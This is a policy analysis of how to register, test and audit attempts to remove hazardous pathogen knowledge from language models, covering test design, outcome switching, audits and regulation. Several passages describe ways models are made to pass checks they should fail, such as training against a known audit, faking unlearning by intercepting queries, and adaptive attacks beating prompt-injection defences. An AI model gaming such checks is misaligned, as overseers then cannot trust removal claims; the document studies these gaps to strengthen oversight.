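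A wide interval helps keep a small test from passing, but a careless test can still pass. If the scoring program is broken or the attack is too weak, every model scores badly and they all look alike. The FDA warns that sloppiness pushes a non-inferiority trial towards success, whereas it tends to make an ordinary trial fail. A trial therefore needs to be able to detect a difference if there is one, which the agency calls assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency wants companies to say in the protocol how they plan to assess this. For a removal test, the developer could attack a model that is known to be hiding the knowledge. If the attack doesn't bring the knowledge back, a pass on the model being tested isn't evidence that its knowledge was removed.

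### How many questions would a five-point margin take?

A standard formula gives the number of questions, n, that each model has to answer:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / M²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of questions that the two models should get right if the removal worked, and M is the margin. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false pass to 2.5% for a model exactly at the margin and to less for a worse one. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives a real success an 80% chance of passing, and setting it to 1.28 gives a 90% chance.

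If both models are expected to score 30%, a test with a five-point margin and a 90% chance of passing needs 1,766 questions (10.51 × 0.42 / 0.0025).

| Margin | Questions for an 80% chance of passing | Questions for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 442 |
| 5 points | 1,319 | 1,766 |
| 2.5 points | 5,275 | 7,062 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. By the same formula, a test with 25 questions could reliably rule out only differences of about 42 points or more, which is larger than the gap between the original model and one without the knowledge. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), a paper on detecting suppressed knowledge, evaluated some of its recovery attacks on 25 question pairs with one random seed. That may be enough to explore an idea, but it couldn't support a claim of removal with a five-point margin.

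Both models answer the same questions, so fewer may be enough if the models tend to get the same ones right. Relearning attacks give different results each time, which is a bigger problem because adding questions doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose the score varies between attacks with a standard deviation of two points. With five attacks on each model, the chance that a real success passes falls from 90% to about 71%. With 20 attacks on each, it is about 85%. Relearning runs are short, so 20 should be practical.

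### A worked entry

The table shows a complete entry for an invented attempt on an invented model.

| Field | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | The finished model lacks detailed knowledge of how to grow the pathogen, even for someone with the access and budget listed below |
| Starting model | 8 billion parameters, with its fingerprint; scores 64% on the test questions |
| Comparison model | Same size and design, trained without the forget set, with its fingerprint; scores 28% |
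| Forget set | 12,000 documents, with their fingerprint |
| Retain set | 50,000 general biology documents and 2,000 questions; the original model scores 73% and the finished one must score at least 70% |
| Method and tuning | NPO, with all settings attached; 40 pilot runs on a smaller model, already finished; one run on this model |
| Checkpoint | Step 2,000 |
| Primary outcome | Accuracy of the finished model minus that of the comparison model on 1,800 four-option questions after the attack, scored on written answers; a pass requires a 95% interval entirely below 5 points |
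| Secondary outcome | The same difference without an attack |
| Attacker | Has the weights; trains on 200 forget-set documents for three passes; 20 attacks on each model |
| Check on the attack | It must raise a model with suppressed knowledge to at least 50% |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after the 20th attack, with no extra questions or attacks |
| Deviations | A dated log; anything changed after a result is exploratory |

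The comparison model is the least realistic item in the registry entry, since a developer that could afford to train a good one might release it instead. Most developers would have to use a smaller pair of models or a fixed pass mark, which would weaken their claims.

Now suppose the attempt fails. After the attack, the finished model scores 41% and the comparison model 30%, a difference of 11 points with an interval from 8 to 14. Without the attack, they score 27% and 28%. The finished model gets 71% on general biology, and the attack passes its own check. A faithful report might read:

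> The removal failed. After the registered attack, the model answered 41% of the questions correctly, 11 points more than the comparison model (95% interval 8 to 14), which exceeds our margin of 5 points. Without the attack, the model scored 27%. It scored 71% on general biology. We followed the plan.

A report with a switched outcome might read:

> We removed hazardous biology knowledge from the model. Its accuracy on 1,800 questions about the pathogen fell from 64% to 27%, which is close to guessing and no higher than the accuracy of a model that never saw the material. The model kept its general biology ability. Resistance to further training remains an important subject for future work.

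Every figure in the second report is correct, but the developer has presented the secondary outcome as the main result and mentioned the failed attack only in a remark about future work. A reader with the registry entry could find the switch in a minute by looking for the result of the primary outcome.

### Training the model to pass

The developer in this example knows the attack, the scoring method and the passing score before it starts. It could train the model to withstand exactly three passes over 200 documents, even if the knowledge would return on the fourth. Registration might then do harm by making a false success look like a correct prediction.

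Research on computer security gives good reason to worry about this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) examined 12 defences against people who try to misuse or hijack language models. Researchers had typically tested such defences against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. All 12 failed once attackers studied the defence and worked hard to beat it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the same gap for attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. On one model, the strongest attack's average success rate across several defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks could adapt. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 points.

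*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) describes a case closer to removal. The researchers tried to infer what a model's training data contained from its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. One defence deleted the most revealing tokens and cut the attack's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is chance. Attackers who knew about the defence raised the score back to 0.694 by looking for a different trace, so much of the information was still there.

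Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, trained models directly on an audit so that developers could show users that a deletion had happened. The audit measures how much less probable a text has become since unlearning and checks whether this drop separates the forget set from the retain set. Three of the 11 unlearning methods they tried mostly did badly on it, so they trained the models from those methods further to make the drop larger. This raised the audit scores by more than 0.30, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

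The paper discloses that the training objective and the audit use the same statistic. The final system also drafts answers with the original model and discards any the audit would flag. Users may find this acceptable, but the developer is still running a model that contains the material that was supposed to be removed. Passing this audit is therefore very weak evidence of removal.

Somebody other than the developer should have some control over the test. A developer that designs its own test knows what is in it, so keeping the plan out of a registry wouldn't hide the test from it.

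### What an outside evaluator can keep back

One option is to register the attacker's budget instead of the exact attack. The entry might allow 200 documents and 100 hours on one graphics processor, and let an outside evaluator choose the method after receiving the finished model. The developer would then have to prepare for any attack within that budget, and the easiest way to do that may be to remove the knowledge from the model.

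Letting the evaluator choose the attack gives it the same kind of freedom that the entry took from the developer. An evaluator that tries 30 attacks and reports the most damaging one may have found a lucky result, or an attack that taught the model the answers. To address this, the entry can require the evaluator to pick the attack using half of the questions, score it on the other half, and run the same attack on the comparison model. The evaluator should also report how many attacks it tried.

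Another option is a sealed test, in which the evaluator writes the questions, registers their fingerprint, and tells the developer only the subject, format and pass mark. The developer can practise on similar questions of its own. The evaluator has to run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor, because the developer can record any questions sent to its own servers.

A sealed test also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. No method can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst picked features that seemed to match the labels in both sets, combined 500 of them and measured the result on the held-out examples.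 Accuracy was above 63%, because the analyst had already used those examples to choose the features.

Their solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, reveals as little as possible about the held-out data. The analyst submits a measurement based on the training data. If the held-out data give nearly the same figure, the algorithm returns the training figure. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it returns no more figures. In the simulation, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy.

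A removal test can use an even simpler version, in which the evaluator says only "pass" or "fail" and testing ends at the first pass. Before its third submission, the developer has learned only that the first two failed. Any set of questions that those two models failed would have produced the same answers, so the developer has almost no information it could use to tailor the third model to the real questions. Dwork and colleagues' analysis implies that the total risk of a false pass then grows at most in proportion to the number of submissions. If the registry allows three submissions, a false-pass rate of about 0.8% for each keeps the total below 2.5%. Exact scores would give the developer much more information about the questions, and this correction would no longer be enough.

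The developer should therefore explore using its own practice questions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar division for science in general, with one set of data for finding ideas and another for confirming them before publication.

### Would a fresh test make the count unnecessary?

Registering every attempt takes a lot of work and relies on developers being honest. The strongest alternative is to ignore the history and have an independent party test only the final model, using questions and attacks that nobody has used before. Earlier failures don't make the surviving model any more dangerous, so a regulator could reasonably decide not to count them.

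This works well against lucky passes. In the earlier example, a developer with 27 failed attempts had a 75% chance of an apparent success. If a fresh test wrongly passes 2.5% of failed models, the chance that one of those failures passes both tests is about 2%, even if the evaluator doesn't know about the other 26.

The evaluator still needs to know how many models the developer has submitted for fresh tests, including to other evaluators. A developer that submitted eight models in which unlearning had failed would have an 18% chance of getting at least one past a test with that false-pass rate. Someone therefore still has to keep a count of submissions, although it would be a much shorter one.

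A fresh test is less helpful if it has the same gaps as the developer's test. Suppose one removal method works 90% of the time and another works 2% of the time. Both tests pass every real success, but the developer's test also passes 5% of the failures and the fresh test passes 2.5%. The table shows the probability that a model that passed really lacks the knowledge. In the last row, half of the failures that passed the developer's test did so because of a gap that the fresh test shares.

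| Tests passed | Method that works 90% of the time | Method that works 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's test only | 99% | 29% |
| Both tests, with unrelated errors | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| Both tests, with a shared gap | 99.7% | 44% |

If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the fresh test nearly removes the difference between the methods. If both tests miss the same knowledge, a model from the unreliable method is still more likely than not to have kept it. The number of failed attempts helps a reader tell which column applies.

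Recent work on verification suggests that shared gaps are a serious problem. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked unlearning in image classifiers in two ways. In one, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an image into a label. In the other, they left the model unchanged, intercepted queries about the images in the forget set and returned the kind of answer the model gives for unfamiliar images.

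Three different checks of the models' outputs accepted these fakes about 97% of the time on average, so at least 90% of the fakes must have passed all three. Adding a second or third output test would have helped an evaluator very little.

Zhou and colleagues did much better with a verifier that compares the internal activity of the original and finished models, and checks whether it has changed more for the forget set than for similar retained images. It accepted 98.9% of real removals of a whole class and 94.9% of real removals of individual images, and rejected over 99% of the fakes. The comparison images and pass mark stay hidden until the developer has submitted the model.

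These results are encouraging but come only from image classifiers. Even when the researchers left a quarter of the forget set in the training data, the verifier accepted 84% of the class removals and 65% of the removals of individual images. A model that kept a quarter of its knowledge about a pathogen could still be dangerous. The main experiments also used fakes designed to fool output tests rather than the new verifier. The researchers argue that the new verifier would be hard to fool, but a developer that had studied it might find a way.

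Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also found traces in language models that output tests, including a fresh set of exam questions, could easily miss. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of unlearned models could still identify which texts belonged to the forget set, even when forget quality suggested success. Models with more of this leftover information tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the material. A model may recognise a forgotten text without being able to recite it, so the traces alone don't prove that an attacker could recover the knowledge.

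A fresh test by an evaluator with the weights is more useful than a count of failed attempts for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because even a complete count can't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The count matters more for claims about a method, which a developer may want to reuse on its next model. An evaluator who knew that 26 attempts had failed would also have good reason to spend longer attacking the model from the 27th.

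## Which attempts would have to be registered, and how would a missing one be found?

What a duty to register every removal attempt requires depends on how "attempt" is defined, because a developer could honestly describe the same project as 300 attempts or as three. Someone other than the developer also needs a way to detect missing entries. Otherwise the developer could omit its failures and the registry would still look complete.

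### Three counts of one project

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case starts with 300 pilot runs on a smaller model, then does 12 runs on the full-scale model it plans to release. Nine of the 12 resulting models do badly on quick in-house tests, so the developer sends the other three to an outside evaluator for the deciding test, a relearning attack. Two fail and one passes, and the developer announces that it has removed the knowledge.

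The registry could require an entry for every run, for every full-scale run, or for every model sent to the deciding test. The choice affects both the workload and what readers learn. In its 2016 clinical trial rule, the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that registering a trial would take about eight hours and submitting the results would take about 40 hours. The table applies those figures to the example.

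| What needs an entry | Entries | Hours of work | What the developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 312 | 14,976 | Nothing |
| Every full-scale run | 12 | 576 | 300 pilots |
| Every model sent to the deciding test | 3 | 144 | 300 pilots and nine full-scale runs |

Three entries may be enough for a regulator that only wants to know whether this model is safe to release. If the deciding test wrongly passes 2.5% of failed models, there is about a 7% chance that at least one of three failed models will pass, and the regulator can set a stricter pass mark to allow for that. But another company that wants to use the same method would see one success in three attempts, when the developer had one in 12.

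Because of the in-house tests, the regulator may also be wrong to count only three attempts. If those tests closely resemble the deciding test, the developer has in effect tried all 12 models on it and submitted the luckiest. With 12 independent tries, the chance of a false pass would be 26% instead of 7%. The true chance lies between the two, depending on how similar the tests are, and the regulator can't estimate it from a registry with three entries.

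Requiring an entry for every full-scale run would reveal runs the developer left unreported, but "full-scale" needs a careful definition. If the definition used computing time, a developer could stop each run just below the limit. If it used model size, a developer could experiment on a slightly smaller model. A better definition would cover any unlearning run, however short, that starts from the weights the developer plans to release or from a model derived from them. The fingerprint of the starting model would then settle most disputes about whether a run had to be registered.

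This rule would still leave out pilots, much as US law exempts phase 1 trials from registration. If 19 of 20 methods failed in pilots, the registry would show only the one that worked. It would miss an even larger share of attempts at data filtering, because full-scale attempts cost so much that a developer would run nearly all its experiments on small models.

Requiring an entry for every run closes these gaps but makes it harder to define a run. A job may crash after five minutes and restart. A script may launch 64 combinations of settings with one command. One run may save 20 checkpoints, any of which the developer could publish. Volume is also a problem, since 14,976 hours is about eight years of full-time work for one person. Engineers who had to spend a day on forms before a ten-minute pilot would probably run fewer pilots or stop filling in the forms.

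### When AI agents run the experiments

Until recently, a few hundred pilots could take most of a year, as they did for *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*. AI agents can now do much of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes how agents at the AI developer Anthropic searched for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents could complete 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

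Neither figure is a count of runs, but runs could add up quickly. If 100 agents each launched three short pilots a day, they would run the 300 pilots in the example in one day and 9,000 in a month.

Nobody could write 9,000 entries a month by hand, so the software that launches the runs would add an entry for each one, including those that crash. It already has the model, method, settings and start time, and it can add the scores when the run ends. People would only have to write a plan for each batch of pilots, such as "up to 500 runs of these four methods, within these ranges of settings, scored with this test".

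A registry could therefore ask for different amounts of detail at different stages. In the example, the developer might write five batch plans for the pilots (40 hours at eight hours each), register all 12 full-scale runs in advance (96 hours) and write full reports on the three models that reached the deciding test (120 hours). The software would supply the results of the other runs, so no attempt would be missing from the record. The total is 256 hours, or a little over six weeks of one person's time. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that an entry for a removal attempt takes as long as one for a clinical trial, and trial results include tables of patients' characteristics and side effects.

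### The people who keep the records

Experience at US universities suggests that a registry also needs a small permanent staff. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of the administrators who oversee trial registration at 162 academic organisations.

| Trial records held by the organisation | Median full-time staff supporting registration and reporting |
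|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 to 500 | 0.50 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 0.68 |
| More than 1,000 | 1.00 |

Even the organisations with more than 1,000 records typically had only one full-time post. The figures leave out the time researchers spend on their own entries, and many records belong to old trials that need little attention. The figures also reflect the staffing universities provided, which may not have been enough, given how many trials had missing results.

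The median across all the organisations rose from 0.08 posts in 2016–17 to 0.5 in 2023. Part of the rise may reflect who answered, since the second survey went to the 249 organisations that had answered the first, and about a third didn't reply, while every major cancer centre on the list did. Some evidence suggests that extra staff help. Keyes and colleagues mention that the Medical University of South Carolina reported a 98% increase in compliance within a year of hiring a full-time administrator, although it changed its procedures at the same time.

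In the survey, 57% of organisations with a registration policy gave the lead researcher responsibility, often shared with others, for deciding whether a trial had to be registered. A registry for removal attempts should avoid this arrangement, because an engineer whose run failed has a reason to dismiss it as a quick check that didn't count.

An ethics board normally has to approve a university trial before it starts, so the university has a list of trials that doesn't depend on researchers registering them. At 60% of the organisations in the survey, staff used this list to check whether researchers had registered their approved trials. AI developers have no equivalent list because nobody has to approve an unlearning run, so a registry would need another source for one.

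### Making the laboratory report the study too

EU food law creates a second list by requiring two parties to report the same study. Companies that want to sell a new pesticide, food additive or genetically modified crop in the EU usually have to submit safety studies to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A company could once order several studies and submit only the favourable ones. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) now requires the company to notify EFSA "without delay" of each study it commissions or carries out to support an application. The company gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. The laboratory must send a separate notification that names the company. EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023) tells applicants to submit their notification before the study starts.

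If a laboratory has notified EFSA of a study and the company hasn't, one of them has made a mistake or is hiding something. If both have notified EFSA of a study and the company leaves it out of its application, EFSA can ask why.

The penalty is a delay. EFSA treats an application as invalid if it relies on a study that EFSA wasn't told about in advance, or leaves out one that it was told about, unless the company has a good reason. The company can apply again after supplying what was missing, but EFSA waits six months before it starts to check the new application. If EFSA discovers the omission later, during its safety assessment, it pauses the assessment until six months after the company submits the data.

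EFSA had received 26,473 notifications by late 2024, or about 600 a month since the system began in March 2021 (EFSA, 2024). The 100 agents in the earlier example would pass that total in three months, so a registry that covered pilots would need software to process its entries.

Unlike the FDA, which has never fined anyone for missing trial results, EFSA used its penalty almost at once. According to Meat-Milk, a trade publication, it rejected ten of the first 19 applications for novel foods that it checked under the new system, all because of problems with notification. In six cases, the company had notified a study after it began. (Novel foods are ones that people in the EU did not eat to any significant degree before 1997.)

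It is much less clear that the system has exposed hidden results. EFSA can catch a late notification without the laboratory's report by comparing the dates in an application with its own database. A guest article in NutraIngredients (2023) found that 71% of the tests flagged in rejected applications were routine measurements of what a food contained or how long it kept. Companies had generally notified their animal and human safety studies on time. The rejections therefore seem to reflect confusion over what counted as a study more than attempts to hide unfavorable results. Requiring a separate entry for every crashed run in a removal registry could lead to the same kind of violation.

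Companies objected to the penalty. The European Ombudsman (2024) investigated a complaint about how EFSA treated late notifications for novel foods and found no maladministration. But in its proposal for a Biotech Act (available from the Council of the EU), the European Commission called the existing consequences "too severe", especially for smaller companies, and proposed cutting the delay from six months to three.

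The law also leaves several ways to hide a study:

- **Laboratories abroad.** A laboratory outside the EU has to notify EFSA only if an agreement with its country says so.
- **Studies with another stated purpose.** The duty covers studies meant to support an EU application. CropLife Europe (2022), which represents pesticide makers, points out that a company may start a study for some other reason and decide later to use it in the EU. That is a fair reason for a late notification. But a company could also wait for the results before deciding what the study was for.
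- **Abandoned products.** EFSA publishes the notifications only after it receives an application. If a company drops a product because of bad results, the public never learns that the studies took place.

This system is hard to copy mainly because an AI developer is usually both the company and the laboratory. If it runs all 312 attempts on its own computers, there is no second party to report them. If it rents computers, the cloud company is a second party, but it normally knows only how many processors the developer used and for how long, so it couldn't easily tell an unlearning run from other training. The outside evaluator is the closest equivalent to an independent laboratory, but it sees only the three models that reach it.

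### A list kept by someone outside the project

US rules on good laboratory practice provide a model for work that stays inside one organisation. The rules cover laboratory and animal safety studies of products such as drugs. Section 58.35 requires each testing facility to have a quality assurance unit whose staff are independent of the people running the study. The unit keeps a master schedule of all such studies at the facility, indexed by the product tested. For each study, the schedule lists the test system (such as the species of animal), nature of the study, start date, current status, sponsor and study director.

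An inspector can pick a study from the schedule and ask to see its records, or start with other evidence, such as an invoice for laboratory animals, and check that the schedule includes the study it was for. To hide a study, a facility would have to remove it from the invoices, the archive and the staff's timesheets as well as the schedule.

An AI developer could give the same job to staff outside the unlearning team. They would keep a list of all removal attempts, indexed by model. An inspector could compare this list with the computing records, the engineers' messages and the folders of saved checkpoints. In the example, 12 full-scale runs would leave 12 sets of very large files, unless somebody deleted them.

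The master schedule has weaknesses that a registry of unlearning attempts would share. The facility's own employees keep the schedule, so managers determined to hide a study could pressure them. The FDA sees it only when an inspector visits. The rules also exclude basic exploratory studies of whether a product has any potential use, and a developer could similarly argue that most of its 300 pilots were exploratory.

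### Run logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Most developers already use software that logs their training runs, but an ordinary log is easy to edit. A developer can make it tamper-evident by adding a fingerprint of the previous line to every new line. If someone later deletes the failed run on line 57, the fingerprint stored in line 58 no longer matches the line before it. Changing line 58 to fit would cause the same mismatch at line 59, and so on to the end of the log.

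The developer could still rebuild the log from line 57 onwards. To prevent this, it sends the newest fingerprint to the registry every day, and the registry stamps it with the date. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the runs, so the developer can keep its methods secret, but an inspector who later reads the full log can confirm that nobody has changed it.

This protects the entries in the log but can't reveal a run the developer never logged. To find unlogged runs, an inspector has to compare the log with something else, most obviously the total amount of computing. If the developer's machines did 50,000 processor-hours of work in a month and the logged jobs add up to 49,000, the developer has to explain the other 1,000.

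That comparison can reveal a large run but not a small one. A cluster of 10,000 processors supplies 240,000 processor-hours a day. A one-hour pilot on eight of them uses about 0.003% of that, far less than the ordinary losses from idle machines and crashed jobs.

A developer could also log an unlearning run under a misleading name. Gradient ascent uses almost the same software as ordinary training, so its processor use would look much the same. Access to the forget set is a more reliable sign, since most unlearning methods have to read it. A developer that holds detailed documents about a pathogen should restrict access to them anyway, and its file system can record every job that opens them. An inspector could then look for jobs that read the forget set but don't appear in the registry. The developer could get around this by using an unrecorded copy or a paraphrase, but it would have to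 do so deliberately.

### The evaluator's own count

The outside evaluator can fingerprint each model on arrival and publish how many it has tested, without relying on the developer's records. In the example, it would report three submissions and one pass, regardless of what the developer announced.

A developer could keep the number of reported submissions low by using several evaluators. If it sent one model to each of three firms and only one model passed, the firm that tested that model would truthfully report one submission and one pass. To prevent this, the evaluators would need a shared list of submissions. The list could record the project's name as well as each model's fingerprint, because fingerprints alone would not show that three different models came from the same project.

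The developer could also run its own version of the relearning attack on all 12 models and submit only the one that survives. The evaluator would then record one submission and one pass. A sealed test makes this kind of rehearsal less useful but doesn't prevent it. So although the evaluator's count is the most trustworthy number available, it also covers the fewest attempts.

### Assessors inside the company

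Two AI developers have recently let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of the nonprofit METR the kind of access its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

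People with this kind of access could find omissions that no log would reveal. They could ask an engineer how many times the team had tried to remove the pathogen knowledge, read the discussion of why a method was dropped, or notice a folder of checkpoints that matched no registry entry. They could also judge whether a run labelled as ordinary training was really an unlearning attempt.

Six people can't check thousands of runs, so they would have to decide where to look. Assessors with an agreed scope might not be able to look at all. If OpenAI had asked an organisation to study whether its models deceive people, for example, that organisation would have no particular reason to examine unlearning runs, and perhaps no permission. A developer might also redact the number of failed attempts, arguing that it reveals something about its methods. Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily,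 so an assessor who wants to be invited back may hesitate to accuse the company of hiding runs.

The simplest improvement for a registry would be to have the assessors check whether the list of removal attempts matches what they can see inside the company.

### How often should an inspector look?

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how intensively a regulator should audit unlearning. Its model concerns a company asked to delete people's data, not one that hides failed attempts, but some of the reasoning applies to both.

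The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn by setting ε, which limits how far the unlearned model may differ from one trained without the data. Zero means complete removal. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, more so when people want a larger share of the training data deleted. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, m, and each test costs c. If any test fails, the company pays a fine, p, and has to redo the unlearning properly.

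Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor uses the best possible test and that the tests are independent. Each test then misses the remaining data with probability e^(−ε), so the chance that m tests catch the company is:

D = 1 − e^(−mε)

The auditor in the model keeps the fines. One more test is worth running as long as the extra fine it can expect, pεe^(−mε), is larger than the cost, c. Setting the two equal gives the best number of tests:

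m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

If pε is smaller than c, the auditor does best to run no tests. The table shows the results for a fine 20 times the cost of a test.

| ε (higher means less thorough unlearning) | Best number of tests | Chance of catching the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

As people ask for more data to be deleted, the company unlearns less thoroughly to protect its model, which makes it easier to catch. The paper's main result is that if the fine is high and requests are already numerous, the auditor can then run fewer tests and still catch the company more often. In a simulation with a fine of 20 times the cost of a test, the best number of tests rose at first, then began to fall once people wanted more than 4.5% of the training data deleted. With low fines, the auditor should keep adding tests as requests grow.

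The researchers argue that this fits recent practice, since some EU countries have increased their audits while China has reduced how often it requires them. These two cases are weak support because they differ in so many other ways. The experiments used a tiny model, with 7,850 parameters, that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers also accept that repeated tests of one model may share errors, in which case extra tests would add less than the formula suggests.

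The main result shouldn't be applied to hidden attempts. In the model, a violation that is hard to detect is nearly harmless, because the company has removed almost everything. But an omitted attempt can be hard to detect and still matter a great deal. For example, a developer might hide a single run in which its method failed on the AI model it plans to release. That run would be difficult to find, and a customer would want to know about it. An inspector that depended on fines for its income would tend to neglect such cases, which is a good reason to fund it some other way.

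Lin and colleagues also compare secret audit plans with plans the auditor announces in advance, and find that announcing always makes the auditor better off by its own standards. If the auditor cares mostly about money, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company unlearns less thoroughly. An auditor that cares enough about deletion announces more tests, which leads the company to unlearn more thoroughly. A regulator concerned with safety should therefore publish a high inspection rate and keep to it, without revealing which runs it will inspect.

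The inspection rate a registry needs depends on how many attempts the developer might hide. Suppose an inspector examines a random share, s, of all the developer's training jobs and can recognise any unlearning run she examines. If the developer has hidden h runs, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^h. Inspecting 5% of jobs would almost certainly expose a developer that had hidden all 300 pilots. The chance would be 37% if the developer had hidden nine full-scale runs, and 5% if it had hidden just one. Inspecting 20% of jobs would raise the last two figures to 87% and 20%.

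Spot checks are therefore good at catching developers who habitually leave out failures, but they often miss a single omission. A large penalty can partly make up for this. If hiding one failed run is worth $1 million to the developer and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $5 million for the developer to lose money on average by hiding it. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

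The inspector can, however, check full-scale runs differently from pilots. The example has only 12 full-scale runs, and each starts from weights with a known fingerprint and leaves large files behind. She could look at every job that loaded those weights and use random checks only for the pilots.

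## Who could require registration, and what would be published?

As of December 2026, no major AI rule clearly requires developers to disclose failed removal attempts. Several bodies could build on their existing powers to add that requirement, and the EU's AI Office could do so most easily.

In the earlier example, one of the 12 full-scale runs produced a model that passed the outside evaluator's relearning attack, and the other 11 failed. The table shows who would learn about the failures under each set of rules.

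| Rules | Who must be told about the 11 failures | Who else could find out |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, but only if the results count as "relevant" to the model's risks | The AI Office, by asking for records |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | The state attorney general, through legal action |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | The state attorney general, through legal action |
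| White House accord | Nobody | An outside auditor, who reports to the company's board |
| EU data protection law | Nobody, since one attempt worked | A data protection authority, by asking for records |

### The European code of practice

The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³, a fourteenth of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The chapter would therefore not cover most of the models unlearning researchers use.

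Signing is voluntary for companies, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", how they scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. The samples would help expose a model that passed a removal test only because it produced strings of repeated characters.

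It is debatable whether results from discarded models count as relevant. But the chapter also requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, and a method that failed 11 times out of 12 clearly has one. The chapter requires companies to interpret it together with any guidance from the AI Office, so the office could settle the question by issuing guidance, which would be much quicker than passing a new law.

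The office might hear about some of the failures anyway, because signatories must attach any available reports from the outside evaluators who took part in the required tests, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. In the example, those reports could cover the two models that failed the relearning attack, but not the nine that the developer rejected in-house.

Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, and record the "key decisions" in their risk management. Choosing one model out of 12 looks like a key decision. The office can ask for these records, but it first has to suspect that they contain something relevant.

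The public would learn much less, because signatories publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing a new model of this size, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can comply by summarising only its tests of the released model.

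The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. This ban could matter more for removal claims than the reporting duty does. In the earlier worked example, every figure in the switched-outcome report was correct, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the report was misleading. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if a registered plan had named the relearning attack as the deciding test.

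New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, which relies on published summaries. Even the original requirement applied only to tests of models the developer planned to deploy, so it would probably have missed most discarded unlearning attempts.

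### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. It has four layers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities in areas such as biosecurity, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

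The auditor therefore examines the company's controls rather than its claims about a particular model. A thorough auditor might still ask for the results of all 12 runs, since a company that monitors its models properly should have them. But under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and nobody has to pass them on to the government or the public.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They could include registration of removal attempts in those standards. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

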